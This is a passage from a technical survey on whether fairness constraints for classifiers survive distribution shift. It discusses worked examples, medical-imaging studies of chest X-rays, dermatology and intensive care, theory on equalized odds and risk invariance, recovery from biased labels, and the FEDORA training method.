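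Demographic shift changes only the sizes of the groups, so every rate within a group stays the same, and so does every gap between groups. The overall rate of positive predictions can still change. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) uses this to redefine parity. If $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the rates of positive predictions in the two groups and $\pi$ is the share of people in group 1, the overall rate is $s_0 + \pi(s_1 - s_0)$, which is the same for every mix of groups exactly when the classifier satisfies parity. In environment 1, the plain rule accepts 50% of a population made up only of group 0 and 38% of one made up only of group 1, so the parity gap is 12 percentage points.

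A classifier that is fair between two groups in training can become unfair in a new environment if the mix of another attribute changes. Suppose a classifier accepts 60% of older men and 40% of older women, but 40% of younger men and 60% of younger women. If half of each sex is older, it accepts 50% of men and 50% of women. In a town where 80% of each sex is older, it accepts 56% of men and 44% of women.

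A group can also be too rare in training for anyone to notice how the classifier treats it. The survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) describes a classifier that is fair to two of three groups in training and may fail once the mix of groups changes. In such a case, the classifier may already have treated the third group unfairly in training, and the shift only made that group large enough for the unfairness to matter.

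Giguere and others (2022) designed an algorithm called Shifty to give fairness guarantees under demographic shift without any data from the target environment. The developer specifies the fairness constraints, an acceptable probability of failure, and either the target's demographic mix or a range for it. Shifty trains a candidate model on part of the data, then uses the rest to calculate an upper confidence limit for the model's unfairness under the worst mix in the range. If that limit is within the tolerance, Shifty returns the model; otherwise it returns nothing. As Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, summarize it, the promise is that the constraints hold with high confidence and that performance does not suffer, given enough training data.

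The guarantee allows only the mix of values of the shifting attribute to change. Among people with the same value, the distribution of inputs and labels must stay the same. The base rate within group 1 changes from environment 1 to environment 2, so the guarantee does not cover the parity gap in environment 2.

*Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) tested Shifty on COMPAS, where it reached an accuracy of 0.647 with a parity gap of 0.029. The test gave Shifty the exact target distribution, but Shifty only chose among models that another fairness method had already trained. When the models also had to satisfy equalized odds, unfairness rose to 0.162. A method that reweighted the training data to match the target and then trained a new model was fairer at similar or higher accuracy, presumably because choosing among existing models cannot help if none of them suits the target.

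### Real shifts in medicine

Each of these results assumes that only one thing changes. Schrouff and colleagues checked whether this holds in two medical applications where fairness had failed to transfer.

In the first study, researchers trained a model to identify skin conditions from photographs, using 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states, and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted a case as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three guesses. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on the American data, so a developer who looked only at those figures could have called the model fair, but it was 12.86 points on the Colombian data.

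To find out what had changed, they drew a diagram of which variables influence which, then compared each variable between the two datasets after reweighting the cases so that its presumed causes matched. Every variable differed, and none of the conditions for fairness to carry over was met. The Colombian patients were older. Among people of the same age and sex, three of the 27 categories of condition occurred at different rates. Among patients with the same condition, age and sex, the images differed, partly because Colombian cases tended to include more photographs.

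In their other application, a model used the first 24 hours of intensive-care records to predict whether a patient would stay longer than three days. They trained it on general units of one US medical center and tested it on the center's cardiac units. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was about 7 points in both places. This doesn't show that fairness transferred, because patients aged 45 to 64 got worse predictions than others in the general units and better ones in the cardiac units.

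Correcting the model in the general units then did harm elsewhere. Schrouff and colleagues adjusted its predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups:

| Age gap | General units, after correction | Cardiac units, before | Cardiac units, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | About 0 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy | 0.8 points | About 7 points | 11.4 points |

The reversal among patients aged 45 to 64 may explain this, because a correction that offsets a disadvantage in the general units adds to an advantage in the cardiac units. Correcting for parity worked slightly better. The gap fell to almost zero in the general units but rose a little in the cardiac units, to 0.078.

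One remedy is to use only inputs that satisfy the independence conditions, which guarantees that fairness carries over, but no input in the intensive-care example satisfied them. Schrouff and colleagues conclude that fairness imposed in training provably transfers mostly when the shift is demographic, and they recommend collecting some data early from the places where people will use the model. Their tests can detect a change but cannot rule one out, and their diagrams are simplified. These limits matter little for the main finding, since a more sensitive test could only have found more changes.

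### Fairness at outside hospitals

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger experiment on six collections of chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston collection, covering four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, and sex and race together) and six training algorithms, with a range of settings for each. They measured fairness by the difference between groups in how often a model missed disease, which is one of the two differences that equalized odds requires to be zero.

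In Boston, ordinary training produced gaps of up to 30 points between age groups. Methods that reweight the groups or hide group information closed much of the gap with little loss of AUROC. In recognizing healthy X-rays, however, models with smaller gaps in missed disease had larger differences in calibration between groups, another instance of the conflict between equalized odds and sufficiency.

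When Yang and colleagues tested the models on the other five collections, those with a high AUROC in Boston generally did well on the new data too. But the correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere depended on the task and how patients were grouped. It was 0.98 for detecting fluid around the lungs with patients grouped by age, but −0.50 for detecting a collapsed lung with patients grouped by sex and race together. Of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, three had only a weak positive correlation and five had a negative one, which means that models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

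In a contrary example, a model trained on X-rays from Stanford had almost no gap between the sexes there. In Boston, it classified sick women as healthy 3.9 percentage points more often than at Stanford, and sick men 0.8 points more often.

Some of these changes may come from the labels. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, a 2024 study that used synthetic training images, trained on the Stanford collection and tested on one from the National Institutes of Health, and it notes that the two collections were labelled by different procedures. If two hospitals define an enlarged heart differently, a classifier's measured error rates will change between them even if it classifies the same scans identically.

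Yang and colleagues then asked how a developer with data from Boston alone should choose a model. They discarded models with a poor AUROC, compared eight selection rules, and measured how much less fair each rule's choice was at the outside site than the fairest model available there. Picking the model whose internal features revealed least about the patient's group, as measured by a probe, worked better than picking the one with the smallest fairness gap in Boston. The training algorithm that hides group information by training against an adversary had the smallest average shortfall in fairness over 42 combinations of site, task and grouping.

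The running example suggests how this could happen. A classifier trained in environment 2 with the group as an input labels everyone in group 1 healthy, because so few of them are sick there. In environment 1, the same classifier is right about only 70% of group 1 and misses all of its sick members. A classifier that uses only the flag is 80% accurate for both groups in both environments. Group information helps prediction largely because it stands in for local base rates, which change between environments. A small gap between groups at the training hospital offers less protection, since a model may use the group in two ways whose effects happen to cancel out there.

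### The case against removing group information

In environment 2 of the same example, with groups of equal size, the classifier that uses both the group and the flag is right 85% of the time, and the one that uses only the flag is right 80% of the time. The flag-only classifier also assigns everyone with a raised flag a 63% chance of disease, when the correct figures are 80% for group 0 and 31% for group 1. A hospital that will only treat its own patients has little reason to accept these errors, except that the more accurate classifier never detects the disease in group 1.

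Yang and colleagues list other objections. Some attributes affect disease directly, as sex does in breast cancer, and a model should then rely on them as much as the causal effect warrants. The effects of attributes such as race may run through income or living conditions, so how much a model should rely on them can differ between places and over time. Forcing error rates to match can also make predictions worse for the better-served group without improving them for the others.

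The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Yang and colleagues report a p-value of about $10^{-93}$ for the advantage of choosing models by how little demographic information they encode, but the test appears to compare 1,000 resamples of the same results, and drawing more resamples makes such a p-value smaller. The 42 combinations also share sites, images and models, so they are not independent confirmations. It is uncertain whether adversarial training succeeds because it removes demographic information, since Parikh and colleagues found that one such method left sex almost fully recoverable from X-ray features.

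The problem persists in newer and larger models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a model that can diagnose many conditions, including some it was not trained on, on five X-ray collections from several countries. The model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and these differences were larger than those of board-certified radiologists reading the same kind of images. The model's features also revealed far more about patients' race than the radiologists could tell.

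The second finding may not be the cause of the first. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (June 2026) points out that researchers have often assumed this causal link and seldom tested it. A network can encode a patient's sex without using it in the diagnosis, and error rates can differ between groups because the disease itself presents differently in them. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) tests the link by comparing models that encode the attribute to different degrees and checking whether the fairness gap changes with the encoding. If it doesn't, removing the information would probably not make the model fairer, either in the training environments or in a new one.

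## When does a fairness constraint improve accuracy instead of lowering it?

With unlimited data, a fairness constraint cannot raise accuracy on the distribution that a classifier learns from, because it only rules out some of the classifiers a developer could have chosen. But developers usually care about accuracy in a different setting, such as a new hospital, or about how well predictions match the truth rather than the recorded labels. A constraint that lowers accuracy on the training data can still improve these kinds of accuracy when the link between group and label changes between environments, or when the training data misrepresent one of the groups.

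### A shortcut that stops working

Suppose the two groups are the same size, and in training 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 are positive. As in the running example, the flag marks 80% of positives and 20% of negatives. The most accurate classifier that sees both the flag and the group ignores the flag, because an unflagged member of group 1 still has a 69% chance of being positive, while a flagged member of group 0 has a 31% chance. It accepts everyone in group 1 and no one in group 0, and is right 90% of the time.

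The table shows how this rule and the best rules under two fairness constraints perform when the association changes. The column headings give the share of people whose group matches their label, meaning positives in group 1 and negatives in group 0.

| Rule chosen in training | 90% match (training) | 50% match | 10% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint: accept group 1 only | 90% | 50% | 10% |
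| Equalized odds: follow the flag | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Parity: accept half of each group | 57% | 70% | 83% |

Equalized odds lowers accuracy by 10 points in training, but raises it by 30 points where group and label are unrelated and by 70 where their association reverses. It has no effect on accuracy where group and label match 80% of the time, which is the flag's own accuracy. If they had matched between 20% and 80% of the time in training, ordinary training would have used the flag anyway and the constraint would have changed nothing.

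The parity rule requires the classifier to accept equal shares of both groups. Most of the flagged people belong to group 1, so the classifier has to reject about a third of the flagged people in group 1 and accept about a third of the unflagged people in group 0. In effect, it counts membership of group 1 as a reason to reject, which lowers accuracy in training but happens to raise it once the association reverses.

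### Equalized odds and risk invariance

Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, work out when equalized odds has this effect. They consider "anti-causal" prediction, in which the label causes the features. Pneumonia changes a chest X-ray, for example, and the X-ray doesn't cause pneumonia. Their causal graph has three parts:

- The label $Y$ affects the input $X$ only through some features $X^*$, such as cloudy patches in the lungs.
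- The group $A$ also affects $X$, but not $X^*$.
- $Y$ and $A$ are correlated without either causing the other, perhaps because of how a hospital selects its patients.

They also assume that $X^*$ can be computed from the image, although nobody knows how. In this form of dependence shift, a new environment may change $P(A \mid Y)$ in any way, while the overall share of positives and the rest of the graph stay fixed. A classifier is risk-invariant if its expected loss is the same in all such environments.

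To see why equalized odds implies risk invariance, let $R_{ay}$ be the average loss among members of group $a$ with label $y$. The loss in a target environment is

$$R^t = \sum_{y} P(Y=y)\,\big[\,P^t(A=0 \mid Y=y)\,R_{0y} + P^t(A=1 \mid Y=y)\,R_{1y}\,\big]$$

Only the weights $P^t(A \mid Y)$ vary between environments. If scores have the same distribution in both groups within each class, then $R_{0y} = R_{1y}$, and changing the weights makes no difference.

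Whether the converse holds depends on the loss. If the risk is the same for every choice of weights, $R_{0y}$ must equal $R_{1y}$. When the loss counts mistakes, this equality is equalized odds for yes-or-no decisions. Makar and D'Amour use the logistic loss, which grows as a score moves away from the label. Two groups can have the same average logistic loss with quite different scores, so Makar and D'Amour prove only that the best risk-invariant predictor satisfies equalized odds. That predictor is $P(Y=1 \mid X^*)$, the chance of disease given the features that the disease affects. Like the flag, it fails parity when base rates differ.

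Risk invariance means only that a classifier's loss is the same in every environment, which is also true of a classifier that rejects everyone. Invariant Risk Minimization instead requires that the same final rule be best in every environment, even if its loss differs between them.

The graph is a strong assumption. Makar and D'Amour give the example of an electrocardiogram, on which the same heart condition looks very different in a child and an adult, so there are no features that the condition affects in the same way in everyone.

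### Experiments on chest X-rays

Makar and D'Amour tested this on 21,232 chest X-rays from patients with pneumonia or no finding. They made women 90% of the pneumonia patients and 10% of the healthy ones by leaving out most of the healthy women. They tested the models on six mixes in which women's share of the pneumonia patients ranged from 10% to 95%.

An ordinary network did best on the training mix but got worse quickly as the mix changed. A network trained with a penalty that encouraged marginal invariance relied on sex in the opposite direction, as the parity rule in the table does. Across the four models compared, steadier losses went with smaller violations of equalized odds but not of parity. This is only four models on one dataset, but the pattern matches the theory's prediction.

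The best method in this experiment never imposed equalized odds directly. It came from Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, and has two steps. The first gives each training case the weight

$$u(y,a) = \frac{P(Y=y)\,P(A=a)}{P(Y=y,\,A=a)}$$

which makes group and label independent in the weighted data. In the flag example, positives in group 0 are rare and get a weight of 5, while positives in group 1 get 0.56. The second step penalizes differences between the groups' representations in the weighted data. With group and label independent, marginal invariance no longer conflicts with accuracy, because $X^*$ now has the same distribution in both groups.

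The order of these steps matters because applying the same penalty to unweighted data brings parity into conflict with the differing base rates. Makar and colleagues prove that a penalty that conflicts with the causal graph in this way can bias the estimates, so that enforcing invariance lowers accuracy.

Their X-ray experiment used a similar design. In training, 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia, while half of each group did in the shifted test data. The figures are AUROC, averaged over five runs.

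| Method | Training mix | Shifted mix |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Reweighting alone | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Marginal invariance without reweighting | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Class-conditional invariance | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Reweighting and marginal invariance | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Under the shift, reweighting accounts for 7 of the 13 points gained over ordinary training, and the penalty adds the other 6. The penalty without reweighting performed worse than the full method on both mixes, as the theory predicts. But the class-conditional invariance penalty, which fits the causal graph, did no better than the penalty that doesn't fit it. Makar and colleagues suspect that small batches are the cause. The network learns from a few dozen images at a time, and the class-conditional penalty has to split each batch by label before comparing the sexes. In Makar and D'Amour's version, a batch of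 64 would contain about two men with pneumonia, which is too few to estimate a distribution.

In the first row, ordinary training did poorly even on the training mix. This is puzzling because a network that uses sex as a shortcut should do well while the shortcut works, as it did in Makar and D'Amour's experiment. The standard error for ordinary training was 0.06, several times that of the best methods, so the table is weak evidence of how much accuracy the constraint adds or removes when the test data have the same mix as the training data.

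Makar and colleagues also found that the penalty can help when training and test data come from the same distribution. They used composite photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, and the penalty improved test results even when bird and background were unrelated. The penalty rules out classifiers that use the background. The best classifier isn't among them, so the network has less to learn from a limited number of images. The opening claim that a constraint can't help on the training distribution therefore depends on its assumption of unlimited data.

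### The direction of causation

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues proposed a stricter requirement in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021). A predictor is counterfactually invariant if it would give the same output had the irrelevant attribute been different and everything relevant stayed the same. For example, a classifier that reads X-rays would give the same diagnosis if the patient had been of the other sex.

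Counterfactual invariance can't be tested directly, because nobody can observe the X-ray a woman would have had as a man. But it implies an independence condition that a developer can check in data, and the condition depends on the causal graph. According to Makar and D'Amour's summary of the results, counterfactual invariance implies equalized odds in anti-causal problems, where the label causes the features. In some problems where the features cause the label, the best counterfactually invariant predictor is compatible with parity instead.

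An invented example shows why the direction matters. A firm wants to predict managers' ratings from skill, and half of the men and half of the women are skilled. The managers give good ratings to everyone who is skilled and to half of the unskilled men. A classifier that uses only skill accepts half of each sex, so it satisfies parity. But it accepts all of the well-rated women and only two thirds of the well-rated men, because the other third are unskilled. It therefore fails equalized odds, even though it doesn't use sex. To satisfy equalized odds, it would have to treat equally skilled men and women differently.

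By contrast, a pneumonia classifier that uses only the lungs satisfies equalized odds but fails demographic parity if a larger share of the women than of the men in the data are sick.

Counterfactuals about sex or race are also hard to define, because it isn't clear what would count as "the same person" of a different race, or which parts of that person's life would have to change too. Makar and D'Amour chose risk invariance partly to avoid this question, since risk invariance depends only on measurable losses.

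### Recovering the best classifier from biased data

So far the training labels have been correct. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, ask whether a fairness constraint can make up for data that misrepresent a disadvantaged group, here group 1. They study equal opportunity, the half of equalized odds that requires equal true positive rates.

In the model, the most accurate classifier accepts the same share of each group and misclassifies each person with the same probability $\eta$, so the two groups have equal base rates. The classifier may use a different rule for each group. Some of the positives in group 1 are then removed from the training data.

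Take their illustration, with $\eta = 1/3$, half of each group accepted, and only one in three positives from group 1 reaching the training data. For 1,800 members of group 1, the numbers are:

| Best classifier's decision | Positives in the population | Negatives in the population | Positives in the training data | Negatives in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 600 | 300 | 200 | 300 |
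| Reject | 300 | 600 | 100 | 600 |

In the training data, negatives outnumber positives even among the people whom the best classifier accepts. Ordinary training therefore produces a classifier that rejects everyone in group 1. This classifier makes fewer mistakes than the best classifier on the training data (300 compared with 400), but more in the population (900 compared with 600).

Equal opportunity prevents this because rejecting all of group 1 gives that group a true positive rate of zero, so the classifier would have to reject every positive in group 0 as well, which in practice means rejecting everybody. If group 0 also has 1,800 members, with unbiased data, that would add 300 mistakes there to avoid 100 in group 1. The best classifier satisfies the constraint even on the biased data. It accepts 200 of the 300 remaining positives in group 1 and 600 of 900 in group 0, because positives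 went missing at the same rate among the people it accepts and the people it rejects. Blum and Stangl prove that no other classifier satisfying the constraint makes fewer mistakes on the training data, so constrained training finds the best one. In this case, that holds as long as group 1 makes up less than three quarters of the population.

A parity constraint rules out the best classifier here, because that classifier accepts 42% of group 1 in the training data (500 of 1,200 members) and 50% of group 0.

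Equalized odds works in this case but fails under another kind of bias, where some positives in group 1 are recorded as negatives. Suppose half of them are. The best classifier accepts 300 of the 450 people still recorded as positive, so the true positive rates of the two groups still match. But it now appears to accept 600 of 1,350 negatives in group 1, or 44%, compared with 33% in group 0. Half of those 600 are mislabeled positives, but they count as false positives under equalized odds, which therefore rules out the best classifier. Equal opportunity depends only on recorded positives and still recovers the best classifier, provided group 1 is less than half of the population.

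An alternative is to give the positives in group 1 more weight until their share matches that in group 0. This works for either bias alone, but it can fail when both occur, because the two biases can cancel out in the share of positives. If half the positives in group 1 are labeled negative and two thirds of its true negatives are missing, the recorded share of positives can still be correct, so reweighting would change nothing.

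The model makes simplifying assumptions that make the result easier to prove: unlimited data, equal base rates and mistakes spread evenly over each group. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to arbitrary data distributions. The most accurate classifier must still be fair, but it must also be robust, and the amount of bias must meet certain conditions.

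### Accuracy measured against biased data

The improvement would not show up on a test set with the same bias as the training set. In Blum and Stangl's example, a classifier that rejects everyone in group 1 is 75% accurate for that group on the biased data, and the best classifier is 67% accurate. Their true accuracies are 50% and 67%. A developer who relied on the biased figures would conclude that fairness lowers accuracy for that group by 8 points.

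In *Unlocking Fairness* (NeurIPS 2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan criticize fairness researchers for citing biased labels as the reason for a fair method and then scoring the method against the same labels. When they varied the amount and type of bias under controlled conditions and accounted for it in the scoring, they found that fairness could often improve accuracy. The NeurIPS reviewers liked the idea but called the experimental validation lacking.

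Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, treat the labels as correct and attribute the trade-off to the features. In their example, qualified applicants from both groups average 4 on an exam. Unqualified applicants average 0 in the privileged group and 1 in the unprivileged group. Within each group, the scores of qualified and unqualified applicants each have a standard deviation of 1, so the exam separates the two less well in the unprivileged group.

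With equal numbers of qualified and unqualified applicants, the best cutoff for the privileged group is 2, which misclassifies 2.3% of its applicants. The best cutoff for the other group is 2.5, which misclassifies 6.7%. Equal opportunity requires the two groups to have the same rejection rate among qualified applicants. Lowering the second cutoff to 2 achieves this, but raises that group's error rate to 9.1%, because 16% of its unqualified applicants now pass.

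Dutta and colleagues prove that there is always an "ideal" distribution on which the fair classifier is also the most accurate. In this example, it is one where unqualified applicants average 0 in the unprivileged group, as they do in the other group. The cutoff of 2 is then best for both groups, and the error is 2.3% in each.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because an ideal distribution exists for the fair classifier whether or not any real population resembles it. Dutta and colleagues note that more than one such distribution is consistent with the data. The ideal in this example is also a strange target, because it differs from the real data only in that unqualified people from the unprivileged group do worse on the exam. Their advice on collecting more information is easier to use. If a second test adds a little separation between qualified and unqualified people in the unprivileged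 group, the fair classifier's error for that group falls from 9.1% to about 7.3% on real applicants.

### When only the mix of groups changes

A group may also be too rare in the training data. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, start with demographic shift and a constraint that both groups have the same average loss.

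Suppose ordinary training gives an error of 10% in the majority and 40% in the minority, and the constrained classifier has 20% in both. If the majority is 90% of the training data, the constraint raises the overall error there from 13% to 20%. In a target where the majority's share is $m$, the ordinary classifier's error is $0.1m + 0.4(1-m)$, which exceeds 20% when $m$ is below two thirds. In general, the constraint improves accuracy when

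$$m < \frac{R_{\text{min}} - R_{\text{fair}}}{R_{\text{min}} - R_{\text{maj}}}$$

where $R_{\text{min}}$ and $R_{\text{maj}}$ are the ordinary classifier's losses in the minority and the majority, and $R_{\text{fair}}$ is the constrained classifier's loss in both. If the constraint only levels down, so that both groups end up at 40%, the right side is zero and no change in the mix can make it worthwhile.

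Maity and colleagues ask when training with constraints of the equalized-odds type, which compare losses within each class, finds the best classifier for the target. That classifier must itself be fair, but even then, enforcing fairness on the training data can make the result worse in the target. When the best classifier is fair, constrained training finds it if the bias changes only which groups the positives and negatives come from, not the overall share of positives. Makar and D'Amour allow exactly these changes between environments. Blum and Stangl's missing positives do change the overall share, so recovery in their model depends on how severe the bias is.

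Maity and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, with four groups defined by sex and race. They built a target population with equal numbers in each group and an unchanged share of reoffenders. Over 100 random splits, enforcing equalized odds raised average accuracy in that target from 63.4% to 65.2%, but lowered it from 66.8% to 66.0% on data like the training data. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but they are small, and the reported margins are about one point either way.

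### Fair representations on medical images

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) examines methods that remove group information from a representation. It divides the input into features that the disease causes and features that the group causes. It calls a dataset unbiased if the group features add nothing to the prediction once the disease features are known.

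A fair representation should be effective, meaning that it removes group information that ordinary training would have kept, and harmless, meaning that it keeps everything useful for prediction on the test data. Group information helps prediction when the data are biased but not when they are unbiased. Removing it can therefore be effective only if the training data are biased, and harmless only if the test data are unbiased. A representation can't meet both conditions when the training and test data come from the same distribution.

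One step of the proof wrongly assumes that a representation independent of the group can't use any group features. The parity rule in the flag example is a counterexample, because it uses the group to accept equal shares of each group. The practical conclusion still holds, because a constraint can't raise the best achievable accuracy on the training distribution. Jones and colleagues also allow an exception for limited data, where ordinary training may pick up irrelevant group features by chance. The bird photographs are probably an example.

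They then trained 660 models on X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina, in eleven combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. They damaged the training data for one group in one of three ways and tested on undamaged data:

| Damage to half of one group's positives | Effect of removing group information, compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Blur the image | Helped the damaged group where the group was easy to recognize from the image |
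| Drop the case | Little benefit |
| Relabel as negative | Little benefit |

When the training data was undamaged, removing group information either left accuracy about the same or lowered it. Where the group was hard to recognize from the images, removing this information substantially lowered accuracy for both groups, whatever the damage to the training data. Jones and colleagues suggest that the features for group and disease are more entangled in these images, so removing the group features also harms the disease features.

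The last two rows mostly don't contradict Blum and Stangl's proof that recovery is possible when positives are dropped or relabelled. The main method in these experiments pushes towards marginal invariance, and Blum and Stangl show that parity fails under both biases. Jones and colleagues saw the same pattern with a class-conditional method, which corresponds to equalized odds. In theory, equalized odds also fails when the labels are wrong. It should work when cases are dropped, but there may have been little to recover. In Blum and Stangl's model, losing half of a group's positives misleads ordinary training only if the best classifier is wrong more than a third of the time. The damage in these experiments was also much milder than in Makar and D'Amour's, where sex alone predicted the label correctly for 90% of patients.

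### The same data can have different causes

All these results require the developer to know what is wrong with the data, and the developer often can't learn this from the data alone. In Blum and Stangl's example, the 1,200 records for group 1 contain 300 positives. They could come from a population in which half the group is positive and most of the positives are missing, or from one in which a quarter of the group is positive and nothing is missing. With the same training data, equal opportunity raises accuracy in group 1 from 50% to 67% in the first population but lowers it from 75% to 67% in the second. A developer can't tell from those records which population they came from. Blum and Stangl can estimate how many positives are missing only because they assume that the groups have equal base rates.

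Jones and colleagues leave the question to experts in the field, who may know whether a disease really is rarer in women or whether doctors fail to record it. They also point out that a proper test of any answer needs unbiased data, and a developer who had such data could train on it and would not need the constraint.

Choosing between two finished classifiers takes far less data than training one, which makes this problem a little smaller. If half of group 1 is truly positive, two hundred people from that group with carefully checked labels would usually be enough to show that the constrained classifier is better. They have to be a representative sample of the whole group, because checking the labels of people already in the records would not help if the missing positives are not in the records.

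## How can a classifier be trained under both constraints at once?

Zhao and colleagues propose FEDORA, which aims to keep the loss low in the worst environment with no parity gap in any. To make up for the missing data from the target environment, it generates extra environments by learning to redraw a training image as if it came from another environment. It then trains the classifier to give an image and its redrawn version the same prediction, and to accept both groups at the same rate.

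### Redrawing an image in another environment

FEDORA assumes that three hidden factors generate every input. The semantic factor determines the label, the sensitive factor shows which group the person belongs to, and the style factor depends on the environment. For the kitchen pictures, the factors would be whether the person is cooking, the person's sex, and whether the picture is a photograph or a watercolour. An environment is then a style combined with a particular association between group and label.

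Neural networks called encoders extract the three factors from an image, and a decoder network combines three factors into an image. Together they form the transformation model, $T$, which is trained to minimize several penalties. One measures the difference between each image and the decoder's reconstruction of it from its factors. Another measures how accurately the encoders recover randomly drawn factors from the image that the decoder makes with them. A third is the error of a small classifier that predicts the group from the sensitive factor, so that factor must carry information about the group. The last comes from a network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, and it makes the decoder's images more realistic.

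To make a synthetic example, FEDORA takes four steps:

1. It extracts the semantic factor of a real image and keeps it.
2. It draws a new sensitive factor and a new style factor at random from a normal distribution.
3. It decodes the three factors into a new image.
4. It copies the label from the original and uses the small classifier to read the group off the new sensitive factor.

If the training environments include photographs and cartoons, a photograph of a man cooking might become a cartoon of a woman cooking, still labelled "cooking". The decoder learns only from the training environments, so it is unlikely to produce a watercolour if none of them contains one.

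### The constrained problem and its relaxation

Zhao and colleagues call a classifier $f$ "fairness-aware T-invariant" if, for any two environments $i$ and $j$,

$$f(X^i) = f(X^j) \quad \text{and} \quad \rho\big(f(X^i), A^i\big) = \rho\big(f(X^j), A^j\big) = 0, \quad \text{where } (X^j, A^j) = T(X^i, A^i, j)$$

FEDORA searches for the classifier with the lowest expected loss among those that meet two conditions for every pair of training environments. The prediction must stay the same when $T$ carries an input from one environment to the other, and the parity gap, $\rho$, must be zero in both.

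The maximum over environments no longer appears in the problem. If neither the prediction nor the label changes under $T$, the loss is the same in every environment that $T$ can reach.

A neural network can't meet these equalities exactly, so the next step is to allow two tolerances, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X^i), Y^i)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[d\big(f(X^i), f(X^j)\big)\big] \le \gamma_1, \quad \rho\big(f(X^i), A^i\big) \le \frac{\gamma_2}{2}, \quad \rho\big(f(X^j), A^j\big) \le \frac{\gamma_2}{2}$$

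Here $d$ is the KL divergence, which is zero when two predicted probabilities agree and grows as they move apart.

### Penalties with adjustable weights

Training works through the data in small batches. For each batch, FEDORA makes a synthetic copy of every image and computes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{fair}}$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the real images. The second is the average divergence between the predictions for each image and its copy. The third is the sum of the parity gaps in the real and synthetic batches.

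The network takes a small step that lowers $\mathcal{L}$. The two multipliers then change as well:

$$\lambda_1 \leftarrow \max\{\lambda_1 + \eta\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} - \gamma_1),\, 0\}, \qquad \lambda_2 \leftarrow \max\{\lambda_2 + \eta\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{fair}} - \gamma_2),\, 0\}$$

In primal-dual training, the network's weights are the primal variables and the penalties' multipliers are the dual variables. Each multiplier rises while its penalty exceeds the tolerance and falls otherwise, but never below zero. In Invariant Risk Minimization, the developer instead fixes the penalty's weight and has to guess how large it should be.

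In the experiments both multipliers start at 1, with $\eta = 0.05$ and both tolerances at 0.025. If the fairness loss stays at 0.225, $\lambda_2$ rises by 0.01 per batch and reaches 11 after 1,000 batches. It can fall by at most 0.00125 per batch, because the fairness loss can't be negative.

This becomes a problem with small batches, such as the 22-image batches used for FairFace, a collection of face photographs. If a classifier accepts 10% of women and 10% of men, chance alone produces an average gap of about 10 percentage points in a batch with 11 of each. The fairness loss adds the gaps of the real and the synthetic batch, so this perfectly fair classifier would have a loss of about 0.19, far above the tolerance. At that rate $\lambda_2$ would climb by about 60 over the 7,200 batches of a typical FairFace run, and how strictly FEDORA enforces parity would depend partly on the length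 of training. The real effect is probably smaller, because training uses scores, which vary less than yes-or-no decisions.

The algorithm also simplifies the theory by using a single $\lambda_1$ and a single $\lambda_2$ for all pairs of environments. In the theory, each pair has its own multipliers, so a hospital with a persistent gap would get its own growing penalty.

### What the two theorems guarantee

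The first theorem concerns the distance between the problem that Zhao and colleagues want to solve and the one that the algorithm works on. Let $P^\star$ be the lowest loss under the exact constraints and $D^\star$ the value of the version with tolerances, multipliers, a neural network and $M$ training examples. Then

$$|P^\star - D^\star| \;\le\; L\,(\gamma_1 + \gamma_2) + \xi k\,(1 + \|\lambda^\star\|_1) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\log M / M}\right)$$

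The first term is the effect of the tolerances, and $L$ measures how fast the best loss changes with them. In the second term, $\xi$ is the error with which the network can approximate an arbitrary classifier, $k$ is a constant, and $\lambda^\star$ contains the multipliers that solve a slightly stricter problem. The last term shrinks as the amount of data increases.

The theorem compares two optimal values, so it assumes that training finds the best network for any given multipliers, which nobody can guarantee for a deep network. It also doesn't guarantee that the best classifier meeting the constraints is useful. If only useless classifiers meet them, $P^\star$ is the loss of a useless classifier, and a small difference means that the algorithm's target value is close to that loss.

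The second theorem limits the parity gap in an unseen target. With $n$ training environments,

$$\rho^t(f) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \rho^i(f) \;+\; \sqrt{2}\,\min_i \mathrm{dist}(P^t, P^i) \;+\; \sqrt{2}\,\max_{i,j} \mathrm{dist}(P^i, P^j)$$

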